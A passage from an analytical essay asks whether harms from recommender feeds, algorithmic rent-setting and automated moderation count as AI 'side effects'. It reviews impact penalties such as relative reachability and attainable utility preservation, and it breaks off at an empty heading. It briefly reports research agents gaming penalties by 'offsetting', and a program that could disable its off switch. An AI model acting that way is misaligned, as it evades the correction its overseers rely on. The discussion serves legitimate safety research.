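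A low threshold is easiest to defend for child-safety rules, because a missed abuser may go on to hurt a child. Weighting a missed violation nine or even ninety times as heavily as a wrongful removal therefore doesn't look absurd. At ninety to one, the best rule acts on anything with more than a 1.1 percent chance of violating. But a false accusation of child abuse also does far more harm than an ordinary wrongful deletion, so a system that counts each as one error will accept too many false accusations. Meta's precision figures cover pieces of content, so they don't directly count people who lost an account. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the Oversight Board will examine the company's approach to disabling accounts for the first time.

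About a week before Natalia's suspension, Facebook suspended groups around the world, some on false charges of terrorism or nudity. Meta called this a technical error. The OECD's *Meta AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group Suspensions Worldwide* attributes it to a malfunction in AI moderation, although some of the generated notes beneath the summary acknowledge that Meta had not confirmed AI was involved. A user who loses a group may be unable to tell whether the classifier or the software around it failed.

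### Discord's bugs

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, was more forthcoming in July 2026. Its system compares uploads with known harmful material, and staff are supposed to review a match before the company acts against the user, as Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, explains. The Croatian magazine Bug, in *Discord zbog greške suspendirao više od 8.000 korisničkih računa* (2026), gives the company's account of what happened instead:

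1. The system wrongly matched a harmless image. Discord expects some false matches.
2. It should have paused the user's uploads during the review. A bug made it suspend the whole account.
3. Reviewers looked at the image and cleared it.
4. A second bug prevented the system from lifting the suspension.

Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, apologized for about 200 bans over pictures with grids, such as chessboards, and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. One of the users said Discord had flagged their screenshot from the game Minecraft as child sexual abuse material. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* compares the total with Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, which works out to about one user in 25,000.

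If Discord's account is accurate, the human judgement was sound but the software failed to carry it out. No change to the threshold weights would have repaired the second bug. A stricter match would have reduced the number of people it affected, though, so the two kinds of error compounded each other. Discord also has an interest in calling the failure a bug, because that makes it seem less deliberate.

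### Four causes of wrongful removal

The cases have four distinct causes, which call for different repairs.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Closest case | Place in the 2016 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak classifier | Innocent posts get high scores | Auschwitz Museum posts, 2024 | A failure of learning |
| Threshold choice | The company acts on scores that it knows are often wrong | YouTube, 2020 | A wrong objective, if the weights are wrong |
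| Implementation bug | The software does something nobody chose | Discord, 2026 | An accident outside the five problems |
| Broken appeals | Nobody corrects the mistake | Meta's suspensions, 2025 | Closest to scalable oversight |

Facebook flagged 21 of the Auschwitz museum's posts honouring Holocaust victims for reasons that included nudity and hate speech, according to the OECD's *Facebook AI Moderation Wrongly Censors Auschwitz Memorial Posts*. Meta apologized and restored them. A classifier that had learned more about memorial photographs would have scored these posts correctly under the same objective, so the error looks like what Amodei and colleagues describe as a bad decision caused by poor training data or too simple a model.

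Implementation bugs fit their broad description of an accident, since the system produced harmful results that its designer did not expect. But when a bug bans a user instead of pausing their uploads, the harm does not come from anything the objective omitted.

Checking removals is a little like the robot's problem with the stray phone and the sweet wrapper. A person can usually tell whether a removal was right, but asking about every post would take too much time. YouTube had the same problem when its reviewers went home. Appeals reduce the work because users point out likely mistakes, but they help only when users file them. If users appealed 3 percent of the 5 million innocent posts removed in the first example and won every time, 4.85 million would stay deleted.

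Of the four, only the threshold can plausibly produce a side effect in the 2016 sense, and only if the company leaves something out when it chooses the weights. The wrongful removals are a by-product, as the broken vase was, because a platform would lose nothing if the innocent posts stayed up. But YouTube counted the removals and accepted them in advance, so they were neither omitted nor unexpected. The photographs and customers lost in 2025 are a better candidate, though no public evidence shows whether Meta's system gave them a separate weight.

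### Correct removals that destroy evidence

The closest match to the vase example is a removal that is correct under the platform's rules. Suppose a man films soldiers shooting prisoners and posts the video. The platform forbids graphic violence, the classifier scores the video at 0.98, and the software deletes it within seconds. The removal raises both precision and recall. But a prosecutor may have lost the best evidence of a war crime, and the man may since have died or lost his phone.

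Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that platforms were taking down material that investigators could have used as evidence of serious crimes. When moderation software removes such a video, the harm is a side effect of pursuing an objective that has no term for the value of evidence, and presumably nobody at the company wants it. Giving wrongful removals a higher weight would not save the video, because the objective doesn't count its deletion as wrongful. The baseline is unusually clear, since without the software the video would have stayed up at least until somebody reported it.

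Again, the weak point in calling these removals side effects is the question of what the designer wanted. Platforms can make exceptions for newsworthy footage or keep copies of what they delete, and companies have known about the problem since 2020 at the latest. A video removed before anyone had thought of the problem was a side effect in the full 2016 sense. Whether a removal today counts as one depends partly on whether the company tried to save the video.

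## Whether methods for limiting side effects work on feeds, rents and moderation

A platform could try to stop its software from destroying video evidence by adding a term for evidence to the objective, then adding another for each loss someone notices later. Much of the research on side effects instead concerns a general penalty for changing the world more than the task requires. If the harms from feeds, rents and moderation belong in the 2016 category of negative side effects, such a penalty should help with them.

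### Penalizing change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the idea as a formula. At each step, the program receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. In the vase example, the detour loses the robot two points, so if a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, any β above 2 makes the robot go around. The designer doesn't have to mention the vase, because d is supposed to cover any change. A robot told to make an omelette can still break eggs if the omelette is worth more than the penalty, whereas an outright ban on irreversible acts would rule the omelette out.

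The designer has to choose a baseline and a way to measure deviation from it. The choice of baseline causes more trouble.

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the program began. In one grid, modelled on a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer while the program heads for a goal square. The program can reach the goal just as fast without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, and programs penalized for such losses took the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

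The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the program had never acted. The customer would still have eaten the sushi, so the program has no reason to interfere. The baseline causes trouble in another grid, where the program earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Since the vase breaks in the inaction version, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase stays intact. Many of the programs collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

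With stepwise inaction, the designer compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. After the rescue, the intact vase is part of the baseline and the program can leave it alone. But this comparison misses delayed effects. If the program puts a vase on a belt, then by the time the vase falls, it would have fallen even if the program did nothing at that moment. Designers can address this by simulating the future both after the action and after doing nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) identifies a flaw in this fix. Suppose a program has to open a door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The program is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterward doesn't reduce the penalty, so it has no incentive to close it.

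### Relative reachability and attainable utility

A crude measure of deviation asks only whether the program can get back to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, looks at every state the world could be in. Let R(x; y) be how easily the program can get from state x to state y, from 1 if it is already there to 0 if it can never get there. For a current state c and a baseline state b,

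d(c; b) = (1 / number of states) × sum over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

The quantity d is the average loss of access to possible states, with gains counted as zero. In a world of ten states, an action that permanently cuts off five and leaves access to the others unchanged has a d of 0.5.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the program a set of extra goals that it never has to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward it could still collect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

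penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two extra goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase leaves one at 10 and cuts the other to 4. The penalty is 6, which becomes 0.3 after division by 20, and with λ at 0.67 the robot loses 0.2 points of reward. The goals can be random because a broken vase makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified. AUP also penalizes gains in ability. Otherwise a program could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on increases what it can do.

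Turner and colleagues tested methods for limiting side effects on five small grids. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) with planning passed all five, relative reachability failed two, and an ordinary learner failed three. Krakovna's group reports that relative reachability passes one of the two grids it failed if the formula ignores how many steps it takes to reach a state. AUP avoided the side effects with as few as five random goals.

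A year later, Turner and colleagues' *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested AUP in SafeLife, a game of living and dying cells with billions of possible states. Side effects meant disturbing patterns of green cells that the reward ignored. With a single extra goal, AUP caused 28, 39, 63 and about 75 percent as many side effects as an unpenalized learner on four tasks, and it earned less reward on only one of them. A cruder penalty for changing any cell prevented more damage on two tasks, but the program trained with it earned less reward. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the AUP program stopped moving.

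AUP offers no principled way to choose the weight λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust a similar weight automatically, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it otherwise. On coding tasks and text games, the rate of violations came close to the target rates. None of these experiments involved a feed, a rent or a moderation decision.

### What "doing nothing" means

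In a grid, doing nothing is one of the available moves. A company has to decide what it means.

| Case | "Doing nothing" | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | No feed | Everything useful in the feed counts as a deviation |
| Feed | Newest first | Accounts that post most often fill it |
| Feed | Random order | The posts come from publishers who adapted to the old ranking |
| Rent | Last year's rent | The penalty also blocks rent cuts |
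| Rent | A rent set without rivals' data | Someone has to calculate it |
| Moderation | Leave everything up | Correct removals count as damage |

For a feed, the starting-state baseline would be the opinions a viewer held when he signed up. If he changed his mind after talking to a friend, the feed would have an incentive to steer him back, as the program did with the sushi. Stepwise inaction has the opposite fault, because if a viewer drifts toward extremist channels for a year, his new tastes become the baseline and the feed is penalized only for what it adds from then on. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to make roughly this comparison for committed far-right viewers on YouTube, and found that the recommendations were milder than the viewers' own choices. A penalty based on that comparison would be close to zero, even if the recommender had helped to form those tastes.

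The size of a penalty depends as much on what it measures as on the baseline. Twitter's ranking showed people distinctly angrier posts than a newest-first feed did, so a penalty on anger would be large. A penalty on changes in political attitudes would probably be small for most users, because three months of newest-first feeds did not measurably reduce polarization.

In the block of 100 flats, raising the rent from $1,500 to $1,600 brings in $3,400 more a month. Suppose the program's objective includes a penalty of 37 cents per occupied flat for every dollar of difference between the new rent and last year's $1,500. The penalty on the increase is 94 × 100 × $0.37 = $3,478, which is more than the gain, so the program leaves the rent alone. In a recession, the block would fill 88 flats at $1,500 and earn $132,000, or fill 96 at $1,400 and earn $134,400. The cut would bring in $2,400 more,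 but the penalty on it is $3,552, so the rent stays at $1,500 and 12 flats stand empty. A penalty like this would have discouraged the cuts that the software's users made in the recession of 2008 to 2010.

Penalizing only rent increases would solve that. But someone would first have to decide that higher rents are the harm. The penalty would then be an ordinary term for tenants in the objective, and the designer would not need a general impact measure.

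Stepwise inaction makes the rent penalty much weaker. The penalty applies only in the month of the increase, because the higher rent is the default from then on, while the landlord collects the extra $3,400 every month. That adds up to $40,800 over a year, so the penalty per dollar would have to exceed $4.34 to prevent the increase, up from 36 cents.

The rent a landlord would set without rivals' data is a better baseline. Economists already use something like it. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the added markup as a deviation from independent pricing, though doing so took a large model of renters' demand. RealPage could get a rougher version of the baseline by running its software without the private data. But a landlord who knows that rent can just charge it, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

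For moderation, the natural baseline is to leave every post up. Suppose the company that considers a missed violation nine times as bad as a wrongful removal adds a penalty of 1 for each post it takes down. If a post has a probability p of breaking a rule, leaving it up costs 9p and removing it costs (1 − p) + 1, so the software removes it when p exceeds 20 percent. Without the penalty, the threshold was 10 percent, so the company could have had the same result by raising the threshold to 20 percent.

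Overman and Bayati's self-adjusting weight would face the same difficulty, because it requires feedback after each action on whether harm occurred. A platform mostly learns of a wrongful removal when the user appeals, and few users do.

### Whose options the penalty protects

An impact measure helps when software can choose between ways of removing a post. Hiding a video but keeping the file enforces the rule as well as deletion does, and the platform can restore the video later, so the war-crimes footage would survive. With relative reachability, even a small penalty for irreversible actions favors hiding the video, unless storing it costs more than the penalty. The gridworld agent faces the same choice between a reversible and an irreversible action when it decides where to push the box.

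That works because the prosecutor needs the platform to be able to restore the video. In general, though, both formulas count what the program can still do, which can miss what the people it affects have lost. After a rent increase, the pricing program can still cut the rent next month and find a new tenant, so it has lost few options. The family that moved across town has lost its home and perhaps the children's school, and the formulas don't count those losses unless the designer includes them.

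The problem is worse for feeds. A feed that could push a viewer to the right and later push him back would keep all its options open. The version of relative reachability that ignores the number of steps would then give it no penalty, and AUP, according to Turner and colleagues' analysis, only lightly penalizes actions that are easy to reverse. A feed that is better at changing minds might therefore get a smaller penalty. This follows from the formulas, but none of the studies above tested it on a feed. A designer could choose extra goals that represent the viewer's interests, such as his ability to find news he would have trusted a year ago, but that requires a model of the viewer, which the impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

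### When the baseline is bad

Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something about how the world comes to be the way the designer wants. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already made it so. The inaction baseline assumes that events now under way will make it so, and the stepwise inaction baseline assumes that people keep adjusting as the program acts.

All three assumptions can fail. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee on the passenger does not count as a side effect when the baseline is a crash. They write in the 2020 paper that the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. If the default has bad outcomes, the program did not cause them, so "they don't count as side effects".

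That makes sense for a robot, which shouldn't be penalized for changes in the weather. It suits moderation much less well. If the baseline is to leave everything up, a campaign of threats against a user is part of the baseline, and deleting the threats counts as the impact. But the platform built the place where the threats appear and profits from it, so its inaction isn't neutral in the way a switched-off robot's is.

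A baseline can also contain the harm that the penalty is meant to prevent. If joint pricing had already raised a rent from $1,500 to $1,525 by last year, a penalty for departing from last year's rent would discourage lowering it again. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022) cites research showing that Facebook delivered housing and job advertisements unevenly by race and gender, partly because of its own predictions about who would find them relevant. Correcting that skew would be a large deviation from a baseline set by last year's audience.

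### Penalties on changing tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) adapts the approach to feeds. Its baseline is a set of "safe shifts", changes in taste that the designer trusts. One is no change at all, which the paper calls very crude. Another is the change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations. The ideal comparison would be a person who knew about all the available content and chose freely, but nobody has data on such people. Random recommendations at least remove the feed's influence over which content the user sees.

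The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and what they chose, so that it infers their tastes and how those tastes move.
2. Simulate how the same users' tastes would develop under a new recommender, before anyone deploys it.
3. Train the recommender on a sum of three scores: how much the user engages with an item given his present tastes, how much he would have engaged given his original tastes, and how much he would have engaged given the tastes that random recommendations would have produced.

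Suppose a feed could turn a cookery fan into a gambling fan. He would then give gambling videos 9 points, but he would have given them 1 before the change and 2 if he had been shown a random feed, for a total of 12. Cookery videos that score 6 on all three counts total 18, so the feed keeps showing cookery. Without the penalty, it would compare only the first scores, 9 and 6, and choose gambling.

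In the paper's simulation, some tastes made users more predictable, and so more profitable to serve.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by original tastes | Score by random-feed tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalized recommender's high total is unsurprising, since it trained on that total. A similar gap appeared when it trained only on the learned model of users, which is more useful to know because a real company could build such a model from its logs. The loss of engagement, which the paper calls slight, is about 30 percent in the table and about 14 percent with the learned model. Given how Mark Zuckerberg reportedly reacted to proposed fixes at Facebook, he seems very unlikely to accept either loss.

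To use the method, a company needs records from varied recommenders, a sufficiently accurate model of how tastes lead to clicks, and a baseline it trusts. The researchers chose a setting in which a recommender that plans ahead would manipulate its users, and they say real settings may differ. They also expect real users' tastes to change in more complicated ways, for example through beliefs about the world.

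### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, describes a way to remove the reward for changing a delicate state, such as a user's political beliefs, without limiting how much that state changes. The program scores each action by the reward it would bring if the state developed as it would have under some default action.

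The paper's example is a program that wants an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the program could barge him into the river. An ordinary program does so. Under the path-specific objective, the program calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worthless, and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, the program uses the short path, because the default now has him in the river. (It doesn't help him out, which nobody put in the objective.)

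An aside in the paper is relevant to rents. It lists the market price of an asset as a possible delicate state, since influencing it deliberately may be illegal. In the earlier example of two blocks across the street from each other, raising one block's rent costs that block $4,200 and brings the other $8,000 as tenants move over. If the objective excludes gains that pass through the neighbour's occupancy, only the $4,200 loss remains, and the program doesn't raise the rent. This is the same as telling each program to maximize its own building's revenue, which antitrust law more or less requires already. The method can't prevent ordinary rent increases, because the tenant's payment is the reward itself.

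For feeds, the researchers tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender. They marked users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence users' loyalty to the service. With the method, interests drifted less, accuracy fell only slightly, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Some drift remained, and interests drifted a little even when recommendations were random.

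That remaining drift is a serious limitation here. The method works against harm that arises because the feed gains by changing the user, but the limited evidence on radicalization suggests that it is a by-product. The paper raises the possibility that the content a given user finds most interesting is also what would radicalize him, and leaves it to future work. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would at least count that change.

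The method also requires a default policy and a causal diagram of the user. Except for effects one step ahead, experiments such as a company's A/B tests can't identify the quantities the method needs without further assumptions.

### Asking people

Surveys look like a simpler way to learn what a feed leaves out. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) says it may be impossible to build a system that avoids "bad" without also defining "good". That is a reason to want surveys, and it also counts against impact penalties. A rule against false news doesn't tell a feed which true stories to show. An impact penalty has the same gap, since it limits how far the feed can go to get clicks but leaves clicks as its objective.

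Liu and Dean are more pessimistic about measurement. They compare a feed with a car's autopilot, whose engineers can define a collision, predict the car's motion from physics and add sensors where they need them. A feed's engineers might want a rule that recommendations must not make the user more depressed, but they see only clicks and viewing time. Liu and Dean consider surveys of mental state too imprecise for this kind of engineering. Even good surveys might not be enough, since Milli and colleagues' survey-based feed may have had an echo-chamber effect.

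| Method | What it needs to know | Where researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Every state of the world and the routes between them | Small grids |
| Attainable utility preservation | A do-nothing action and some extra goals | Small grids and SafeLife |
| Preference-shift penalty | User records, a model of choice and a trusted baseline | Simulated users |
| Path-specific objective | A causal diagram, a list of delicate states and a default policy | A toy grid and a simulated feed |
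| Survey-based ranking | Users' considered opinions of what they see | A hypothetical feed from 806 Twitter users' timelines |

None of these studies reports using its method in a live product. In 2022, Stray and his co-authors, who included staff at Meta, Google and Spotify, still listed feedback that doesn't depend on users' behaviour as an open problem.

### Remedies in use

Companies and governments have changed all three kinds of system, apparently without drawing on any of this research. RealPage's limits on using rivals' data came from an antitrust suit. Meta raised its removal thresholds after an election, and lawmakers wrote the European rules on explanations and complaints. According to Liu and Dean, YouTube Kids switched to pre-approved creators after a journalist found violent and sexual videos there. The older system relied on complaints and received few, because small children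 can't be relied on to flag a disturbing video.

Some of these remedies still resemble the research. YouTube's 2019 rule on borderline videos penalizes only one named side effect, though it is the one people were complaining about. Appeals are closer to AUP's reasoning. Turner and colleagues want a program to avoid irreversible acts so that its designers can still correct a mistake, and an appeal can restore a post only if the platform kept it.

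The practical remedies also work on companies that don't want them. RealPage's data limits, for example, come with a monitor. An impact penalty, however, does nothing unless the operator sets its weight above zero, and a landlord who does so gives up revenue.

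## Arguments for and against classing these harms as side effects

The case for recoding the three harms has four premises, a conclusion and a practical claim:

1. A system optimized a narrow objective.
2. The objective had no term for what the system damaged.
3. Pursuing the objective caused the damage.
4. The designers did not want it.
5. The harm is therefore a negative side effect.
6. Recording it as one helps people prevent the next.

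The evidence for the premises is uneven.

| Premise | Radicalizing feeds | Higher rents | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No term for the damage | Mostly | No, since the rent is the revenue | Usually false, though the term is small |
| Pursuit caused the damage | Yes for what users see, unproven for lasting beliefs | Probably, by a few percent | Yes for low thresholds, no for bugs |
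| Designers did not want it | Plausible until the warnings | Unlikely | YouTube accepted it in advance in 2020 |

None of the three kinds of harm clearly meets every criterion for a side effect. Narrower harms, such as households being priced out of a building or a filter deleting war-crimes footage, come closer.

### Who already uses the label

Turner and colleagues mention radicalizing recommenders in a single clause of their introduction, but the example fits awkwardly with their explanation of why side effects are bad. They write that breaking factory equipment is bad because it hampers later work toward the "true" objective, which includes people's preferences about the factory. By that reasoning, radicalizing a viewer counts as damage only if the true objective covers his opinions. If a platform cares only about viewing time, it loses nothing as long as he keeps watching.

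In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon urged effective altruists to work on recommenders. They blamed the software for "hard-to-measure side effects", including damage to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. Carvalho later used almost the same phrase.

Vendrov and Nixon added a note in October 2021 conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms directly to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". They said their main argument didn't depend on it much, since it rested on the hope that lessons from recommenders would carry over to more powerful AI. They estimated that people use the big platforms for 2.4 billion hours a day, or about 100 million years per year. They assumed that better recommenders would improve that time by 1 percent, which gave a loss of a million years of healthy life annually. This estimate is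 loose because the 1 percent, which they call conservative, is a guess.

All three works use the "side effect" label to introduce a project about something else. Their usage makes the label familiar but is not much evidence that it is right.

### Whether a feed is the right kind of optimizer

A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay objected that alignment research is about systems that act deliberately and plan in unfamiliar situations, which recommenders don't do. A co-author replied that a small but growing share of recommenders learn by trial and reward, and that these can carry out complex new sequences of actions toward an objective. They also constantly meet new situations because the world changes. The commenter still thought that most programs that learn this way are better described as repeating what worked before, with possible exceptions among the largest game-playing systems.

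The commenter may be right that most feeds don't plan ahead, but this does little to weaken the case for calling their harms side effects. Planning matters when a system uses harm as a means to its objective, but harm can occur as a by-product without it. A program that scores each post separately, without accounting for later effects, can still cause a user to lose sleep.

It is harder to say whose objective counts. Engineers choose the weights, managers pick the winner of each A/B test, and the company wants revenue. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) treat metric selection, staff incentives and even cultural beliefs as parts of an AI system. If the system includes all of that, its objective is roughly the company's, and adding a term to a formula can't fix it. Those who class these harms as side effects can reply that the 2016 definition concerns the objective somebody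 gave the program, which can often be named. That reply works, but it doesn't explain why the objective was narrow.

### What the objective left out

Every objective leaves out almost everything; a moderation program's objective, for example, has no term for the price of bread. If omission from the objective were enough to make a harm a side effect, almost any harm from software would qualify. The argument for classing these harms as side effects therefore needs a further condition, that including the omitted thing in the objective would change what the system does.

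This condition separates two harms that the rent cases run together. Let R be a block's monthly revenue, which is also the total its tenants pay. Suppose the designer subtracts the tenants' payments with a weight of v. The objective becomes

R − vR = (1 − v)R

If the weight v on the tenants' loss is below 1, the program chooses the same rent as before. In the example of the 100 flats, a weight of one half cuts the score for a $1,500 rent from $147,000 to $73,500 and the score for a $1,600 rent from $150,400 to $75,200, so $1,600 still scores higher. At v = 1 every rent scores zero, and above 1 the program does best by collecting nothing. No weight produces a moderate rent, because the tenants' loss and the landlord's gain are the same dollars. The landlord and tenants disagree about who should have the money, and the designer did not overlook that disagreement.

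Omitting the loss to the four households that the higher rent keeps out, however, can change the decision. The landlord gains $3,400 a month from the increase, or $850 for each of these households. If losing the flat costs each of them more than $850 a month, a program that counted their loss in full would leave the rent at $1,500.

Content-moderation objectives usually already include a term for wrongful removals. If a company treats a missed violation as nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, someone who rejects that ratio disagrees with the company's values. Calling the wrongful removals a side effect hides this disagreement by suggesting that the company forgot to count them.

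### Evidence of cause

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, count a harm as an AI harm only if it is directly linked to the system, meaning it would not have occurred if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. They exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi because staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check. The same test would exclude harm to a viewer who would have reached the same extremist channels through a friend's link.

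A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's essay challenged its evidence of harm. Two of the four links it offered as evidence were news articles. A third led to a study of phones and cognitive capacity, and he asked why recommenders should be blamed for that when email could just as easily be the cause.

The AI Incident Database accepts *alleged* harms, so a database doesn't have to settle whether a harm is a side effect before coding it as one. But coding a mechanism goes further than recording an alleged harm, because it specifies how the harm came about. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children by kind of harm and kind of failure. They warn that pairing the two asserts a documented association, not a causal mechanism. A side-effect code could carry the same warning to avoid overstating the evidence, but it would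 then be less useful to anyone who wants to know which change would prevent the next case.

### Operators who know

Raji and Dobbe dispute the premise that the designers did not want the harm. They match three of the problems in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to real cases. For side effects, they point to operators who know whom their priorities will hurt.

Raji and Dobbe's Netflix example fits the 2016 definition poorly, but their point about incentives is a good one. Subscribers could sue over the exposure of their viewing records because American law gives such records unusual protection. They doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that protection. They contrast this with screen addiction among young people, which carried less legal risk and had "yet to meaningfully influence corporate decision-making". On this account, what a company takes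 care to avoid depends on who can make it pay, and has little to do with what its designers overlooked.

They also count the harms of building a system, such as the loss of privacy when developers collect images of millions of people's faces to train face recognition. These harms are real, but no change to a reward function would affect them, so it would be better for a database to give them a separate code.

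The 2016 paper partly answers this by remarking that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which include harms the operator knows about. Raji and Dobbe accept this and call their own point complementary to the externality view. The remaining dispute is about remedies, because a better objective function helps only if the designer wants to avoid harming people.

A drawback of counting harm that the operator knows about and accepts is that the argument no longer depends on what designers wanted. "Side effect" then means little more than "externality", which is already an established term in economics.

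### Harm that continues after a warning

Suppose a company launches a new ranking in January. In July a staff researcher finds that it spreads hostility, and in October an executive reads her report. Engineers finish testing a fix in December, but the company is still using the January ranking the following June.

The harm done in February was an accident in the 2016 sense because nobody expected it, but by the following June somebody had decided to keep the ranking, so the harm done then was not an accident. The August harm is harder to classify because only one employee at the company knew about it. It is reasonable to stop calling such harm an accident once someone with the power to change the system has credible evidence of it and has had time to act.

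Companies can benefit under this rule by not looking for harms, so it needs Roff's category of negligence alongside it. The rule also depends on how good the evidence was. For example, an executive could learn from a report that a feed favours angry posts without learning that it is turning viewers into extremists.

A single label can't describe a case like this, or like Facebook's 2018 weights, because the right answer changes with the date.

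In ordinary speech, a known effect can still be a side effect, like those listed on a drug's leaflet. The word "accident" does imply surprise, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) links the two terms by listing side effects among the causes of accidents. One could separate them again by using "side effect" only to describe how the harm arose and recording what the operator knew elsewhere.

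### The systems-safety alternative

Systems safety is a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complicated organizations such as airlines and nuclear plants. Its practitioners first define the losses they want to avoid, then look for hazards, the conditions that can lead to those losses. They examine the whole organization, including its management, and expect to find several contributing causes. An accident can happen even when every part works as specified.

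Kroll and colleagues apply this to AI and draw on disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had warned against launching below the rockets' design temperature, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from deciding the matter. They find recurring patterns across such cases:

- Organizations underestimate risks, or split knowledge of them among many teams.
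- Growth and deadlines outweigh safety.
- Staff learn to keep bad news to themselves.
- Managers assume that safe parts make a safe whole.
- Designers push responsibility down to operators and users.

Several of these fit the commercial cases better than a missing term in the objective does. Kroll and colleagues cite former Meta employee Frances Haugen's testimony that the company systematically ignored its researchers' findings on Instagram and teenage girls' mental health. They also describe how an organization can hold a nurse responsible for a chatbot's bad advice because she failed to catch it. RealPage's insistence that property managers are free to reject a recommended rent is similar, though the managers, unlike the nurse, share their employer's interest in the outcome.

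Liu and Dean take the same approach to recommenders. They trace widely reported failures to flaws in how the system handles the loop in which users react to what it shows them.

Kroll and colleagues say that people inside a system generally act in good faith, and that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. But they also say that in many famous disasters the hazards were well known beforehand. These claims can both be true if the people who knew could not change the design, which is a reason to record who knew, not just whether "the company" did.

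According to *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, the standard systems-safety method of accident analysis deliberately looks for how and why an accident happened, not who was to blame. That suits aviation, where the airline, the pilot and the passengers all want the plane to land safely. It suits rent-pricing less well, because landlords and tenants have no such common aim, and an inquiry that left out who gained from higher rents would miss the main fact. *AUDITA* proposes keeping one record that can serve both a blame-free review and a court.

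Outsiders also can't see most of what the method needs. A reporter may learn that a feed shows angry posts, but seldom that a deadline cut short the safety review. Sometimes the narrow explanation is also more useful. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used past spending as a proxy for medical need. It underestimated how sick Black patients were because less money had been spent on them for the same conditions. They classify this as poor perception of risk, which is fair, but the obvious first fix is to replace the proxy.

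### What a code would let analysts count

A working side-effect code would let an analyst find, in one search, cases now filed under unrelated headings, such as a scheduling program that ignores workers' need for steady hours and a filter that deletes evidence. The analyst could then check what each objective left out and whether companies that added the missing term had fewer incidents afterward. The existing codes, as the database entries show, don't allow this.

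Her totals would still be hard to interpret. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's classification schemes to the whole collection. They also list counting the harm that one model spreads across many people as an unsolved problem. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, note that incident databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years rarely appear. The databases would therefore undercount harms from feeds in particular.

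The code wouldn't change what companies must report, either. The EU's AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, defines a "serious incident" by the harm that resulted, so the definition covers a feed that worked as designed as well as one that broke.

Classing a harm as a side effect can correctly identify what an objective left out and still suggest a poor fix. If engineers conclude that a feed's objective left out anger, they may add a penalty for it. Vendrov and Nixon warned that a feed built this way might dampen anger that people ought to feel, such as anger at a genocide. The practical premise is therefore weaker than it first appears, because the label helps engineers find the gap in the objective but not decide how to fill it.

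### Whether coders would agree

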